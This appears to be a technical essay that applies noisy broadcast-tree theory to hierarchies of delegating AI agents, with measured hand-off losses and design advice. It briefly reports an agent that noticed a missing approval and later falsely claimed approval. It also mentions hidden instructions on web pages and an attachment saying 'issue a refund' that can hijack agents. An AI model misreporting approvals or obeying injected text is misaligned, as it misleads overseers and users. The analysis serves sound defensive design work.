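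They prove this at every noise level for two rules, AND and XOR. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The proof for AND runs two grids from opposite source bits with the same noise and shows that the two grids eventually agree at every node in a layer. XOR outputs 1 if the inputs differ. Each node's bit is then a sum of the source's bit and many noise bits, so recovering the source amounts to decoding one bit of an error-correcting code. For NAND, they give a condition that would imply the same result and numerical evidence that the condition holds.

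*Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata* (Bresler, Guo and Polyanskiy, 2022) uses a computer-assisted proof to show that every shared rule fails when the noise is low enough. It also combines earlier results to show that recovery is impossible above a flip probability of about 0.105, whatever the rules. The range in between remains open because no one has proved that more noise cannot help on grids, though this may seem obvious.

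A random network with two parents per node and NAND rules works up to a noise level of 0.089, so the wiring matters as well as the number of parents. In a grid, neighbouring nodes share parents, and errors collect in unbroken runs. A node at the edge of a long run has one correct parent and one wrong one, and nothing nearby indicates which is which. Random wiring scatters the wrong nodes among different children, where correct copies can outvote them.

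Makur and colleagues conjecture that recovery is possible at low noise in three-dimensional grids, where most nodes have three parents. They show that such a grid with majority rules is equivalent to a version of Toom's rule, a known method of storing a bit in a noisy two-dimensional array. Under that rule, patches of errors shrink from their corners.

In *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids*, Jiradilok and Mossel (2024) studied nodes that pass on numbers. Each edge adds Gaussian noise, and each node averages the values it receives. They found that the signal from a single source vanishes in grids of every dimension, though slowly in two dimensions. If the noise on each edge has the same variance as the source, the best weighted sum of the values in layer 100 of the two-dimensional grid still has a correlation of 0.39 with the source. I think this result is only weak evidence against the conjecture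 for three dimensions, because majority voting amplifies a weakened signal when the noise is low, and averaging never does.

### What the extra parents cost

A node with three parents receives three messages instead of one and must wait for all of them before it can pass anything on. The messages also have to cross between branches that a tree would keep separate.

The more serious drawback is that the method depends on independent errors. Suppose that, with probability ρ, all three copies reaching a node are duplicates of a single copy, so the vote corrects nothing. This can happen in effect when AI agents built on the same model check one another's work. At ε = 0.1, each layer multiplies a weak signal by 1.2 − 0.4ρ, so the message dies out once ρ reaches one half.

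An error that affects a whole layer is worse. When a shared mistake reverses every copy sent to a layer, every vote in that layer comes out reversed, and the layers below receive the wrong bit with no sign of disagreement. If this happens with probability 1% at each layer, the observer's accuracy is at most 83.4% after 20 layers and 56.6% after 100, however wide the network is and however many parents each node has.

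## Measuring how much is lost at each hand-off between AI agents

Applying these thresholds to a hierarchy of AI agents requires an error rate for each hand-off. The 3% loss in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is assumed, not measured. Measured rates vary so much with the model, the prompt and the kind of message that it is safer to test the system one intends to use than to borrow a figure from another.

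### Planting a known instruction

The simplest test uses an instruction with two equally plausible versions, such as "quote prices with tax" and "quote prices without tax". The experimenter picks one at random, gives it to the parent agent along with its other instructions, lets the parent write its brief as usual, and records which version the child follows. The choice has to be random because, if it were always "without tax", a child that leaves out tax by default would seem to have received the instruction even if the brief never mentioned tax.

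Before the test, the experimenter has to decide what counts as kept, lost or reversed. Matching words is not enough, because *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) points out that a condition can stay in the text that agents pass along but stop working as a prerequisite. If "send only after legal approves" becomes "legal approval is pending", the message still mentions approval but no longer requires the child to wait for it. A better test puts the child in a situation where the two versions lead to different actions.

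The experimenter should also read the brief. If it lacks the instruction, the loss is a shared error, but if it contains the instruction and one child ignores it, the error belongs to that child alone.

### Losses, reversals and additions

Suppose that a hand-off loses the instruction with probability ℓ and reverses it with probability r. A child without the instruction that guesses between the two versions is wrong half the time. The flip probability is therefore r + ℓ/2, and since θ is 1 minus twice the flip probability:

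θ = 1 − ℓ − 2r

A reversal costs twice as much as a loss. In each row of the table, 80 of 100 hand-offs keep the instruction.

| Other 20 hand-offs | Flip probability | θ | bθ² with three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lost | 10% | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| 10 lost, 10 reversed | 15% | 0.7 | 1.47 |
| 20 reversed | 20% | 0.6 | 1.08 |

The formula assumes that the child guesses when the instruction is missing. If the child always uses the same default instead, the second eigenvalue is still 1 − ℓ − 2r, but the noise becomes asymmetric. A child might also notice that the instruction is missing and tell its own children so. In that case, if no hand-off reverses the instruction, recovery requires only b(1 − ℓ) > 1 rather than b(1 − ℓ)² > 1. The same condition applies to the constraint that could only disappear. The experimenter should therefore record what children do when the instruction is missing.

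A constraint that is either present or absent has to be counted differently, because agents can add it by mistake as well as lose it. Half the trials should leave the constraint out. A test that always includes it measures the loss rate ℓ but not the addition rate a, and the second eigenvalue, 1 − ℓ − a, depends on both.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in business workflows, describes a case in which an agent recognised that an approval was missing and later sent a message claiming approval. In the same workflow, 137 of the 146 first summaries that the study assessed dropped a manager's expression of uncertainty, but drift in the scope of the task stayed between 0 and 3.3% at every hop. A hand-off therefore has no single error rate, and the rate for the instruction that matters may be far from the average.

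The number of trials needed depends on how close the system is to the threshold. The standard error of θ is at most √((1 − θ²)/n) for n independent trials. If θ is about 0.8, about 140 trials are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 and so distinguish it from 0.577, the critical value for three children. Rare losses take more trials to measure. If none occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is still about 3/n.

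### What one hand-off loses

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build AI agents for business tasks. In the main set-up, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and delegated the coding to a subagent, which saw only the orchestrator's written instructions and the files in a shared workspace. The finished program could read attached documents only if it used an exact field name, which the orchestrator knew. A hand-off loss occurred when none of the orchestrator's messages to the subagent contained this name.

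This happened in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. Only 126 of the builds were for tasks with attachments, and among those the loss rate was 23%. Compliance review accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, out of 42 builds, and its specification had no section on the interface. The specification for customer calls explained how to decode the file, and only one of that task's 42 builds lost the name.

Compliance builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. Some of this gap is probably due to the models rather than the hand-off, because weaker models lost the name more often and may have built worse programs anyway.

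| Model | Builds that lost the field name, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are largely immune to this failure, but zero losses in 18 builds is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 15%.

The measured rate is also a lower bound. If the orchestrator supplied the name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted the omission as an implementation error rather than a hand-off loss. A build with several messages counted as a loss only if all of them omitted the name, so the rate per message could be higher. The audit also could not detect the loss of domain rules or customers' answers, which have no exact wording to search for.

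Tracing each failure to its source changed the count a lot. Another 25 builds failed because they returned the wrong response fields. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never obtained the fields from the customer, and in the other six, the subagent had received them but still made a mistake. Someone who inspected only the finished programs could have blamed the hand-off for all 25.

Agents can also damage a message by adding to it. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models from 2025 for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, GDP growth rates and the launch years of products. The study compared a model without tools, a single agent with web search, and two orchestrators that could not search for themselves. One orchestrator had to delegate every search, and the other could choose whether to delegate.

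| Set-up | Accuracy on facts from before the training cutoff | Accuracy on facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation did little harm when the answer might have been in the orchestrator's training data. On newer facts, it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, and by far more in some cases. GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% with forced delegation. But forced delegation helped Qwen, the smallest model, in six of eight comparisons.

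One cause was that orchestrators added details to their queries that the user had not given. With forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title referred to, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. When asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, it told the subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. In the tree model, this corresponds to a child faithfully copying a message from its parent that was already wrong.

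These accuracy figures cannot be converted into θ, because distorted queries, failed searches and losses on the way back all contribute to the gap between a single agent and a delegated system. Isolating θ would require counting how many queries still matched the user's question.

### Why one hop is not enough

If every hop has the same error rate and errors are independent across hops, the correlation with the original message after n hops is θⁿ. This often doesn't hold in practice, so the next step is to test it on a chain of several hops.

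In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as deadlines and the names of people responsible, through six agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue the whole brief in a set format. A strong model then used each message to answer twelve questions, and Zeng scored the answers against the original facts.

When a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, relayed the briefs, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every format. All the facts survived when the agents used ordinary prose and were told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Making each agent analyse the brief before passing it on changed the results by less than two percentage points.

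A much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters lost between 18% and 39% of the facts. The last column of the table gives the share that would have survived if every hop had lost as much as the first.

| Format, weak model | Facts left after one hop | Facts left after six hops | Six hops at the first hop's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the precision instruction | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 82% | 61% | 30% |
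| JSON with fixed fields | 80% | 75% | 26% |
| Key–value lines | 77% | 62% | 20% |

Extrapolating from the first hop predicts the result at the sixth fairly well for prose, but greatly overstates the eventual loss for the other three formats. In those formats, the first hop converts prose into a rigid format, which is harder for a weak model than copying text already in that format. With JSON, the first hop lost 20% of the facts and each later hop lost about 1%. The tree calculations can account for this if the first edge has its own θ.

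Strong models do not copy this well under every prompt. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3.0 Flash agents to share "the important parts" of a 195-word news article, and tracked 26 details through 100 chains of 100 hops. On average, 8.8 details (34%) reached the end. Asking a final agent to write for a human reader recovered none of the lost details, as the data processing inequality predicts for facts the agent cannot find elsewhere.

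Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 hops. A constant loss of about 5% per hop would match the decline over those hops, but would leave less than 1% of the details after 100. Instead, the average levelled off because the fragile details were lost early and mostly durable ones remained. The name of the city survived in every chain and the dates in about 35%, while hedged statements had a half-life of one hop. An average over many details therefore doesn't show how quickly any one of them is lost.

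Hedges were poorly preserved both here and in the business workflow that *EAIR* examined. Instructions may lose conditions such as "unless" or "only if" in the same way, although Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test instructions.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing whether the original message is still recoverable. They started chains from ten texts on the same subject, with wording that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank from 4.8 to 0.6. The tentative texts became more confident and the assertive ones less confident, so a reader of the final texts could learn little about the original tone.

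Differences in model, content and length could also explain why Zeng's strong relay did so much better. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the prompt matters. It reran an experiment whose instructions told agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", but removed that phrase. The messages then drifted from the original significantly faster. An estimate of θ is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model.

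The amount lost also depends on the task. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models with seven to nine billion parameters repeatedly translated English texts into other languages and back. When several models took turns and each round passed through at least two other languages, less than 8% of the factual content was still accurate after ten rounds. In one example, a report that a lorry driver had been fined became one about a vehicle receiving compensation, which reversed the meaning. Stricter prompts and less random sampling reduced the errors. These models are now far behind the best, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but changing a message at every step is still a harder test than copying it. Zeng cites a more recent delegation study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such large drops require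 either a weak model or stages that transform the content.

### Whether later agents correct an error

The tree model assumes that a child is equally likely to copy its parent's bit whether that bit is right or wrong. Zeng tested this assumption by replacing a person's name with a wrong one after the third hop, and the agents preserved the wrong name about as well as the correct one. The wrong name was still there three hops later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the change, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%.

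The test used only the weak model. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so even a careful agent could not have spotted it. An instruction that conflicts with the rest of a brief might be easier to repair. An experiment could test this by planting a reversed instruction halfway down a chain, with and without evidence in the brief that contradicts it, and counting how often later agents restore the original. Zeng detected no damage to the other eleven facts, but an error in a fact that others depend on could spread to those others.

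### Measuring the way back up

To measure the upward fidelity γ, the experimenter gives a child a known yes-or-no result and compares the verdict the child sends with the one its parent records. If the two differ in a fraction q of trials, γ is 1 − 2q. A child that reaches the wrong verdict but reports it accurately does not lower γ.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) show how to locate a loss more precisely. They check which facts reached the final reader, and compare its answers with the same model's answers when it has all the evidence. If a needed fact never arrived, the problem is in the report, but if everything arrived and the reader still made a mistake, it is in how the reader used the report.

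Tests found losses both in what the message contained and in how the reader used it. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. When each reported only its own probability that the two matched, the combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the facts, it was right in all 60. Reporting only probabilities had discarded facts needed for the answer, so even a perfect link between the agents could not have helped. In another task, the reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

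A subagent's report can also leave out failures. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation, where the orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer. Telling subagents to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures from 35% to 44% under forced delegation, but lowered GPT-OSS's from 73% to 64%. Orchestrators questioned at most 0.3% of correct answers, though they delegated 6% to 9% of correctly completed tasks again.

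A designer who plans to combine reports by majority vote doesn't need to estimate γ and θ separately, because only their product γθ matters in the two-way model. To measure it, the parent can pass down a planted instruction, ask the child which version it received, and record the reply. If the recorded reply matches the parent's version 82% of the time, γθ is 0.64.

### Siblings that fail together

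To measure shared error, the experimenter gives the same brief to two children and records how often both fail. The parent has to write a new brief for each trial, because a hundred children reading one brief reveal almost nothing about how often briefs are wrong. If each child fails with probability p, the correlation between their failures, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines it, is:

ρ = (probability that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p))

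Suppose that each child ends up with the wrong version of a two-version instruction 10% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is therefore (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33. The siblings agree in 88% of trials, so the correlation between their bits is 0.76. The correlation between parent and child is 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by the square root of 0.76 gives φ = 0.918, the correlation across the shared edge, which corresponds to a shared flip in 4.1% of trials. Each child also flips the bit independently in 6.4% of trials. Because the shared flip affects every child, adding more children cannot raise accuracy above 95.9%.

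Running a second set of trials in which the parent writes a separate brief for each child helps to find the cause of the joint failures. If they mostly disappear, the common brief was responsible. If they remain, reading the briefs shows whether the parent is making the same mistake in every brief or the children are misreading good briefs in the same way.

*The Six Sigma Agent* bounds the system's error by (1 − ρ) times the error with independent agents plus ρ times p. For eleven agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, with ρ about 0.99, the bound is 4.95%, barely below the error rate of a single agent. The paper nevertheless says that these agents can reach a failure rate of a few per million, so the conclusions it draws from its formula need care.

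The closest measurements of sibling correlation come from agents answering the same questions rather than carrying out the same brief. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) finds that models from the same family often succeed and fail together more than models from different families. Correlations were often higher still when agents communicated in a chain or a debate, and they varied widely between benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If this carries over to delegation, a stronger model could make fewer errors at each hand-off and still have a higher ρ.

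The second study mainly measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure cannot be used to find ρ because an instruction with two possible versions has only one wrong version, so the result would always be 100%.

### From chains to trees

None of these experiments estimates all the quantities that the tree model needs. Zeng, like Ghafouri and Ferrara, tested only chains. Srivastava et al. and Stojanovska et al. tested a single layer of delegation. The research system *SearchSwarm* has only one layer because its design does not let subagents delegate further.

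The MasDrift experiment on actions reserved for the user comes closest to measuring a deeper hierarchy. If each level of supervisors had independently added the 2.7% found with one level, three levels would have given about 8%, but the observed figure was 19.8%. The deeper systems also had more agents, so the excess does not show that each hand-off became worse.

MasDrift tested limits on what agents may do, but most of the other figures concern facts or field names, which are easier to score than goals. An agent can repeat a goal word for word and still pursue something else, and a text search would count that as a perfect copy. The chain experiments are good evidence that strong models can copy explicit details almost perfectly when told to, but they do not establish a value of θ for goals.

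A small two-layer test would fill much of this gap. A parent passes one of two versions of an instruction to three children, each child passes it to three more agents, and the experimenter records which version each of the nine leaves follows. In the example at the start, which used the same tree, independent copying errors of 10% made all three leaves in a family wrong 7.4% of the time. If siblings share every error, this figure rises to 18%, but the average accuracy of a leaf stays the same, so the experimenter has to record the results by family.

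## Applying the threshold to a hierarchy of AI agents

A designer who knows the error rate of each hand-off can use the tree model to calculate two very different accuracies. The first is the chance that someone who combines the workers' reports can identify the original instruction. The second is the chance that a particular worker has the right instruction. Branching can keep the first high at any depth, but it does not improve the second.

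### How delegation fits the model

An instruction might have two versions, such as quoting prices with or without tax. A main agent writes briefs to several supervisors, each supervisor writes briefs to several workers, and the workers send reports back up the hierarchy. Published work covers only part of the comparison between this system and the tree model.

| Tree model | Agent system | Status |
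|---|---|---|
| Errors along one path | An instruction relayed from agent to agent | Published, with assumed error rates |
| Votes combined level by level | Workers' verdicts passed up through supervisors | Published, tested only in simulation |
| One bit copied to several children | One instruction sent to several subagents | Inference |
| An observer who sees only the leaves | Someone with the workers' output but not the original instruction | Inference |

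The relay estimate comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and the voting model from Liu and colleagues. They compare their condition, a gain α above 1, with the Kesten–Stigum threshold, but point out that it applies only to majority voting. Neither work models an instruction that branches on its way down, so applying bθ² > 1 to briefs is an inference from the mathematics.

The analogy between the tree problem and a hierarchy of agents is weakest for the observer. In the tree problem, the observer does not know the root's bit, whereas a main agent usually still has the user's instruction and can compare each report with it. Recovery matters when no one receiving the workers' output has the original instruction. For example, an auditor may have only the workers' logs, or the reports may be merged into one recommendation that is right only if most of the work followed the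 correct version of the instruction.

### Recoverable is not the same as obeyed

Suppose each agent briefs five others and each brief flips the instruction with probability 0.1. Then θ = 0.8 and bθ² = 3.2, far above the threshold. At depth 10 there are 9,765,625 workers, and the chance that any one of them has the right version is:

(1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 = (1 + 0.107)/2 ≈ 0.554

For recursive majority, the correlation *a* between a node's verdict and its true bit again follows the five-child map:

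new a = (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, where x = 0.8a

Starting from a = 1, the value is (12 − 5.12 + 0.983)/8 = 0.983 after the first level and 0.979 after the second, and it settles at 0.978.

| Depth | Workers | One worker has the right version | Recursive majority recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 25 | 82% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 66% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 55% | 98.9% |

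At depth 10, about 4.4 million workers have the wrong version on average, and yet the vote is right 99% of the time. On the way up, each vote removes most of the errors before they can build up. Nothing does this on the way down, where every agent passes on whatever it received. (The last column assumes that every report arrives intact. If reports also flip 10% of the time, accuracy at depth 10 is 90.8%.)

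If the workers send emails, change files or place orders, the third column is the relevant one. Even with only two layers, an average of 4.5 of the 25 workers act on the wrong version. The probability that all five workers under one supervisor have the right version is 0.9⁶ plus a negligible term for double flips, or about 0.531. For all 25 workers it is 0.531⁵, or about 4%, even though the original instruction can almost always be recovered from their versions taken together.

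For each worker to be right 95% of the time, θⁿ must be at least 0.9. That requires a flip probability below 2.6% with two layers and 0.5% with ten. This condition does not depend on the branching factor.

More branching can increase the risk of harm when agents take irreversible actions. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, models a tree in which some children inherit the authority to take such actions. If each agent with authority passes it to more than one child on average, the chance of at least one harmful action in an unlimited tree stays above a fixed level, however small the risk from each agent. Wang therefore recommends searching widely with agents that cannot cause the harm, and granting authority sparingly. The model is simplified, but the distinction between delegating work and delegating authority applies to any of these trees.

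### What chain-only estimates leave out

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates the loss along a single path. It assumes that 3% is lost at each hop, so 14.1% of the original intent is gone after five hops. To compare this with a tree, suppose that a worker that has lost the instruction guesses between the two versions. Half of these guesses are right, so a worker five hops down acts on the right version 92.9% of the time.

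If each agent briefs three others over the same five levels, with θ = 0.97 and independent errors, recursive majority recovers the instruction from the 243 workers 99.9% of the time. The chain estimate therefore describes a worker who acts alone, but it greatly understates how much the combined reports can reveal.

The book makes a similar calculation for permissions. It assumes an 8% chance at each hop that an agent requests wider permissions than its supervisor has. Without checks, 48.7% of tasks that pass through eight hops end in an action outside the original permissions. A check at every hand-off that refuses 95% of these requests lowers the figure to 3.16%, and a further check on the final action lowers it to 0.32%.

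Neither check helps when an agent stays within its permissions but pursues a different goal. The book assumes a separate rate for this drift, which affects 34% of tasks after eight hops. Removing one hop would lower that to about 30%. It would also lower permission errors from 48.7% to 44.2%, a much smaller reduction than the checks would achieve. All of these rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why a system can enforce permissions well and still carry out the wrong instruction.

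### How far the assumptions can mislead

The calculation overstates recovery when siblings share errors. In the ten-level tree with five children per node, suppose the 10% error rate applies to briefs sent to all five siblings, so that each error misleads all five. Recursive majority is then right 89.1% of the time instead of 98.9%, because voting cannot correct a wrong brief from the root. A single worker is still right 55% of the time, so the average accuracy of individual workers would not reveal the problem.

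Recovery also becomes harder when subagents do different work. "Quote without tax" may apply to every worker, but "check the Norwegian price list" concerns only one. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) describes this as the main difference between agent trees and broadcast trees, because children with different subtasks are not redundant copies and so branching offers no error correction. For an instruction that goes to one worker, b is 1 and the chain estimate applies.

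Many instructions fall in between, and for these b should count only the children that receive the instruction. If two of five children receive it, bθ² is 1.28 instead of 3.2. It is less of a problem if a worker receives the instruction but its report does not reveal which version it followed. Such workers are unreadable leaves, which lower accuracy in a shallow tree but do not move the threshold.

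The tree model assumes that each agent learns the instruction only from its parent's brief. If workers can open the user's original message in a shared folder, it reaches them in one step, so the calculated losses are too high.

A varying error rate can make recovery easier or harder, and it matters where the worst errors occur. Take ten levels with five children per node, where briefs flip 1% of the time on nine levels and 40% of the time on one. If the bad level is at the bottom, recursive majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because nine levels of voting remain to correct the errors. If the main agent writes the bad briefs, recursive majority is right only 68% of the time. A single worker has the right version 58% of the time in both cases. For recovery, then, it is most useful to check the briefs nearest the top. Not knowing the error rate matters less, since majority voting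 does not use it.

The threshold describes the limit of infinite depth, so it is a poor guide to shallow systems. An analysis by He of 7,244 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex found that only 7.8% started a subagent, and no subagent had subagents of its own. With three children per node and a flip probability of 0.25, bθ² is 0.75, below the threshold of 1, but recursive majority after two layers is still right 75% of the time. Whether bθ² exceeds 1 therefore doesn't determine whether a two-layer system is accurate enough to be useful.

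Strategic errors make every estimate too optimistic. Moitra and colleagues' argument about captured branches, repeated for five children per node, guarantees recovery at any depth only up to a flip probability of about 16.5%, compared with 23.3% for random errors. An attacker can also capture many branches at once, for example through a web page with hidden instructions that every worker reads. An unwanted goal common to all copies of a model would also create a shared error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes the same limitation in its own arithmetic, which treats hops as independent even though one adversary may control everything that enters the chain.

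### Getting the right instruction to each worker

Under the tree model, forwarding the user's instruction verbatim to every level should help. If each worker reads the original and misreads it 10% of the time, 90% have the right version at any depth. Partial access helps too. If agents consult the original half the time and otherwise rely on their brief, with a 10% error rate either way, the share of workers with the right version levels off at 83% instead of falling to 50%.

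Forwarding everything has drawbacks. The delegation prompt in *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) forbids the main model to copy the whole question into a request to its search subagent. The main model may ask only for specific missing facts and must do the final reasoning itself. These rules keep the subagent's job small, whereas a subagent given the whole question might try to answer all of it.

A compromise is to forward the constraints word for word in a fixed part of every brief and let each supervisor describe the subtask in its own words. This follows from the tree model, not from an experiment. But if the user's wording is ambiguous, workers built on the same model may all misread it the same way, replacing separate copying errors with a shared misreading.

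Forwarded text should also be labelled with its source. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an attachment to a citizen's complaint contains the words "issue a refund". Once the text is summarised, the next agent cannot tell that the instruction did not come from an official. The book proposes that every message record the source of its instructions and that summaries keep that record. The two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other do not carry such a record, so the designer has to add it.

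Some hand-offs lose the instruction without reversing it, and a worker who notices the gap can ask instead of guessing. Suppose each hop loses the instruction 20% of the time. After two hops, 36% of workers lack it. If they guess, half of them guess wrong, so 18% of all workers silently do the wrong thing. If each brief has a mandatory field for the tax rule, the 36% can see that it is blank and ask. Marking the gap also makes the instruction easier to recover from the leaves. The field doesn't catch reversals, because a field with the wrong entry looks complete.

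A parent can check for reversals by asking the child which version it received and sending the brief again if the answer differs from its own version. Suppose that briefs and answers each flip 10% of the time, independently. The answer matches the parent's version if neither flips (81% of attempts) or both do (1%). The child has the wrong version in one in 82 of the attempts that the parent accepts, so the error rate per hop falls from 10% to 1.2%. A worker ten levels down is then right 89% of the time instead of 55%, and each hand-off takes an average of 1.2 briefs. The check cannot detect an error in the parent's own version, so errors still accumulate with depth.

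Workers can also compare the instructions they received before they act, and the gain depends on whom they ask. In the two-layer system with five supervisors, a majority vote with the four others on the same team raises a worker's accuracy from 82% to 89.3%. This vote can correct the workers' own errors but not their supervisor's. A vote with one worker from each of the other four teams raises accuracy to 95.6%, because the five workers received the instruction through separate supervisors. Layered networks with several parents per node use the same principle at every level.

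Varying the models lowers the correlation between siblings' errors when copies of one model would misread a good brief in the same way, but it does not help when the brief itself is wrong. In that case, either the parent has to write separate briefs or at least one agent has to check an independent source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such a check because using an agent as the monitor raises the question of who monitors that agent.

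### Depth against width

A designer with a fixed number of workers can arrange them in a few wide layers or many narrow ones. The table compares three arrangements of 81 workers, assuming that each link independently flips the message with probability 10% on the way down and that reports arrive intact.

| Arrangement | Layers | One worker has the right version | Recursive majority recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
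| 81 workers under the main agent | 1 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 9 supervisors with 9 workers each | 2 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 3 children per agent | 4 | 70% | 94.8% |

Fewer layers improve both columns, and a single worker gains only because the path is shorter. Adding workers without removing layers improves only recovery, and only up to the limit set by shared errors. It also means more agents may act on a wrong instruction. Wide layers make shared errors more likely in practice, since an agent with 81 briefs to write will probably use a template.

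### One reader or several layers

Reports pose a separate problem, because each layer that summarises them can lose information. Liu and colleagues prove that one reader who sees every worker's report can do at least as well as any hierarchy that processes the same reports, because the reader could imitate the hierarchy. The result holds for any task and any measure of error, but it assumes that the reader makes the best possible use of the reports.

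Suppose that briefs and reports both flip 10% of the time in the two-layer system with 25 workers. If supervisors take a vote and pass up a verdict, the main agent is right 93.6% of the time. If the main agent receives all 25 reports directly and takes the same votes itself, accuracy rises to 98.0% because each report crosses only one noisy link.

A hierarchy becomes necessary when the reports no longer fit in one context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. If the window holds W tokens (the units in which models read text) and each report takes m tokens, one reader can take at most W/m reports. A window of 200,000 tokens can therefore hold 2,000-token reports from 100 workers. In a tree, the limit applies to each node separately, so two layers could serve up to 10,000 workers if the votes or summaries preserve enough information. Shorter reports make room for more workers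 but lose more information on each link. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed branching factor and as long as adding workers still improves accuracy, the best report length never falls as the budget rises.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same argument to reasoning. It compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs, all given the same budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over two sets of questions and four models. All four models are now well behind the best.

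| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Except at the smallest budget, which left almost no room for reasoning, the single agent did at least as well on average, though the difference was negligible with 10,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that one of the models had to read. When they masked 70% of its tokens or replaced 70% with random ones, a sequence of agents did better than a single agent. The theorem assumes a reader that uses its context perfectly, so a long or misleading context can reverse the practical advice even when it fits in the window.

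This is good evidence against adding agents just to think about the same text. It is less relevant to search, where each subagent collects information the main agent does not have. The experiments used no tools, so they did not test that case.

He's model concerns exactly that case. Workers discover N separate findings, and an agent that receives b of them keeps each with probability C × b^(−δ). In a tree with k levels, each finding has to survive k summaries. Since bᵏ = N, the expected number that reach the top is:

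Cᵏ × N^(1 − δ)

The second factor is the same for every arrangement. When contexts are smaller, each finding passes through more of them, so shrinking them does not save more findings overall. Every added level also multiplies the result by C, which cannot exceed 1. Research and search records gave estimates of 0.571 for C and 0.34 for δ. In a separate set of multi-agent records, about one brief in sixteen went off target. With these figures, two levels would keep 53.6% of what a single agent would keep, and three levels would keep 28.7%. Out of 100 findings, about 12 would reach the answer with one level and six with two.

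These estimates of the losses are probably too high. The estimate of C comes from how often an agent mentioned a lone search result in its next turn, so a result that the agent rightly ignored counts as a loss. A subagent's finished report may also survive better than a raw search result. But whatever the exact value of C, adding summaries cannot increase the number of findings that arrive if every summary loses something.

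Depth can still be worthwhile because a main agent that reads a few summaries takes in fewer errors than one that reads every finding, and it costs less to run because it processes less text. In He's model, two levels are better than one at equal cost when there are more than 403 findings. When the aim is to balance findings kept against errors absorbed, the best number of levels is two for a hundred findings and only four for a million. Within the same hierarchy, branching protects an instruction that goes to everyone but not a finding that only one worker holds.

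### A checklist for a two-layer system

Suppose a wholesaler's main agent has to send 25 customers quotes that exclude tax. It briefs five regional supervisors, and each of them briefs five workers. Tests with planted instructions show that 10% of hand-offs flip the tax rule.

1. Does the instruction go to every worker, and does each worker's output reveal which version it followed? Every quote shows whether it includes tax, so b is 5 and bθ² is 3.2. A discount for one customer travels along a single path and reaches its worker correctly only 82% of the time.

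2. Do the workers act or report? If they send the quotes themselves, the designer should expect four or five wrong ones, even though a vote over the 25 quotes would identify the right rule 99% of the time.

3. Do siblings fail together? Suppose that two workers on a team both flip their supervisor's version in 4% of trials, and that supervisors' errors are related in the same way. The vote's accuracy falls to about 95%, and adding workers cannot raise it above 95.9%. The main agent's briefs to the supervisors should come first for checking, because an error there can affect all 25 quotes.

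4. Do the reports fit in one context? Twenty-five draft quotes do, so the main agent should read them itself and not rely on the supervisors' summaries.

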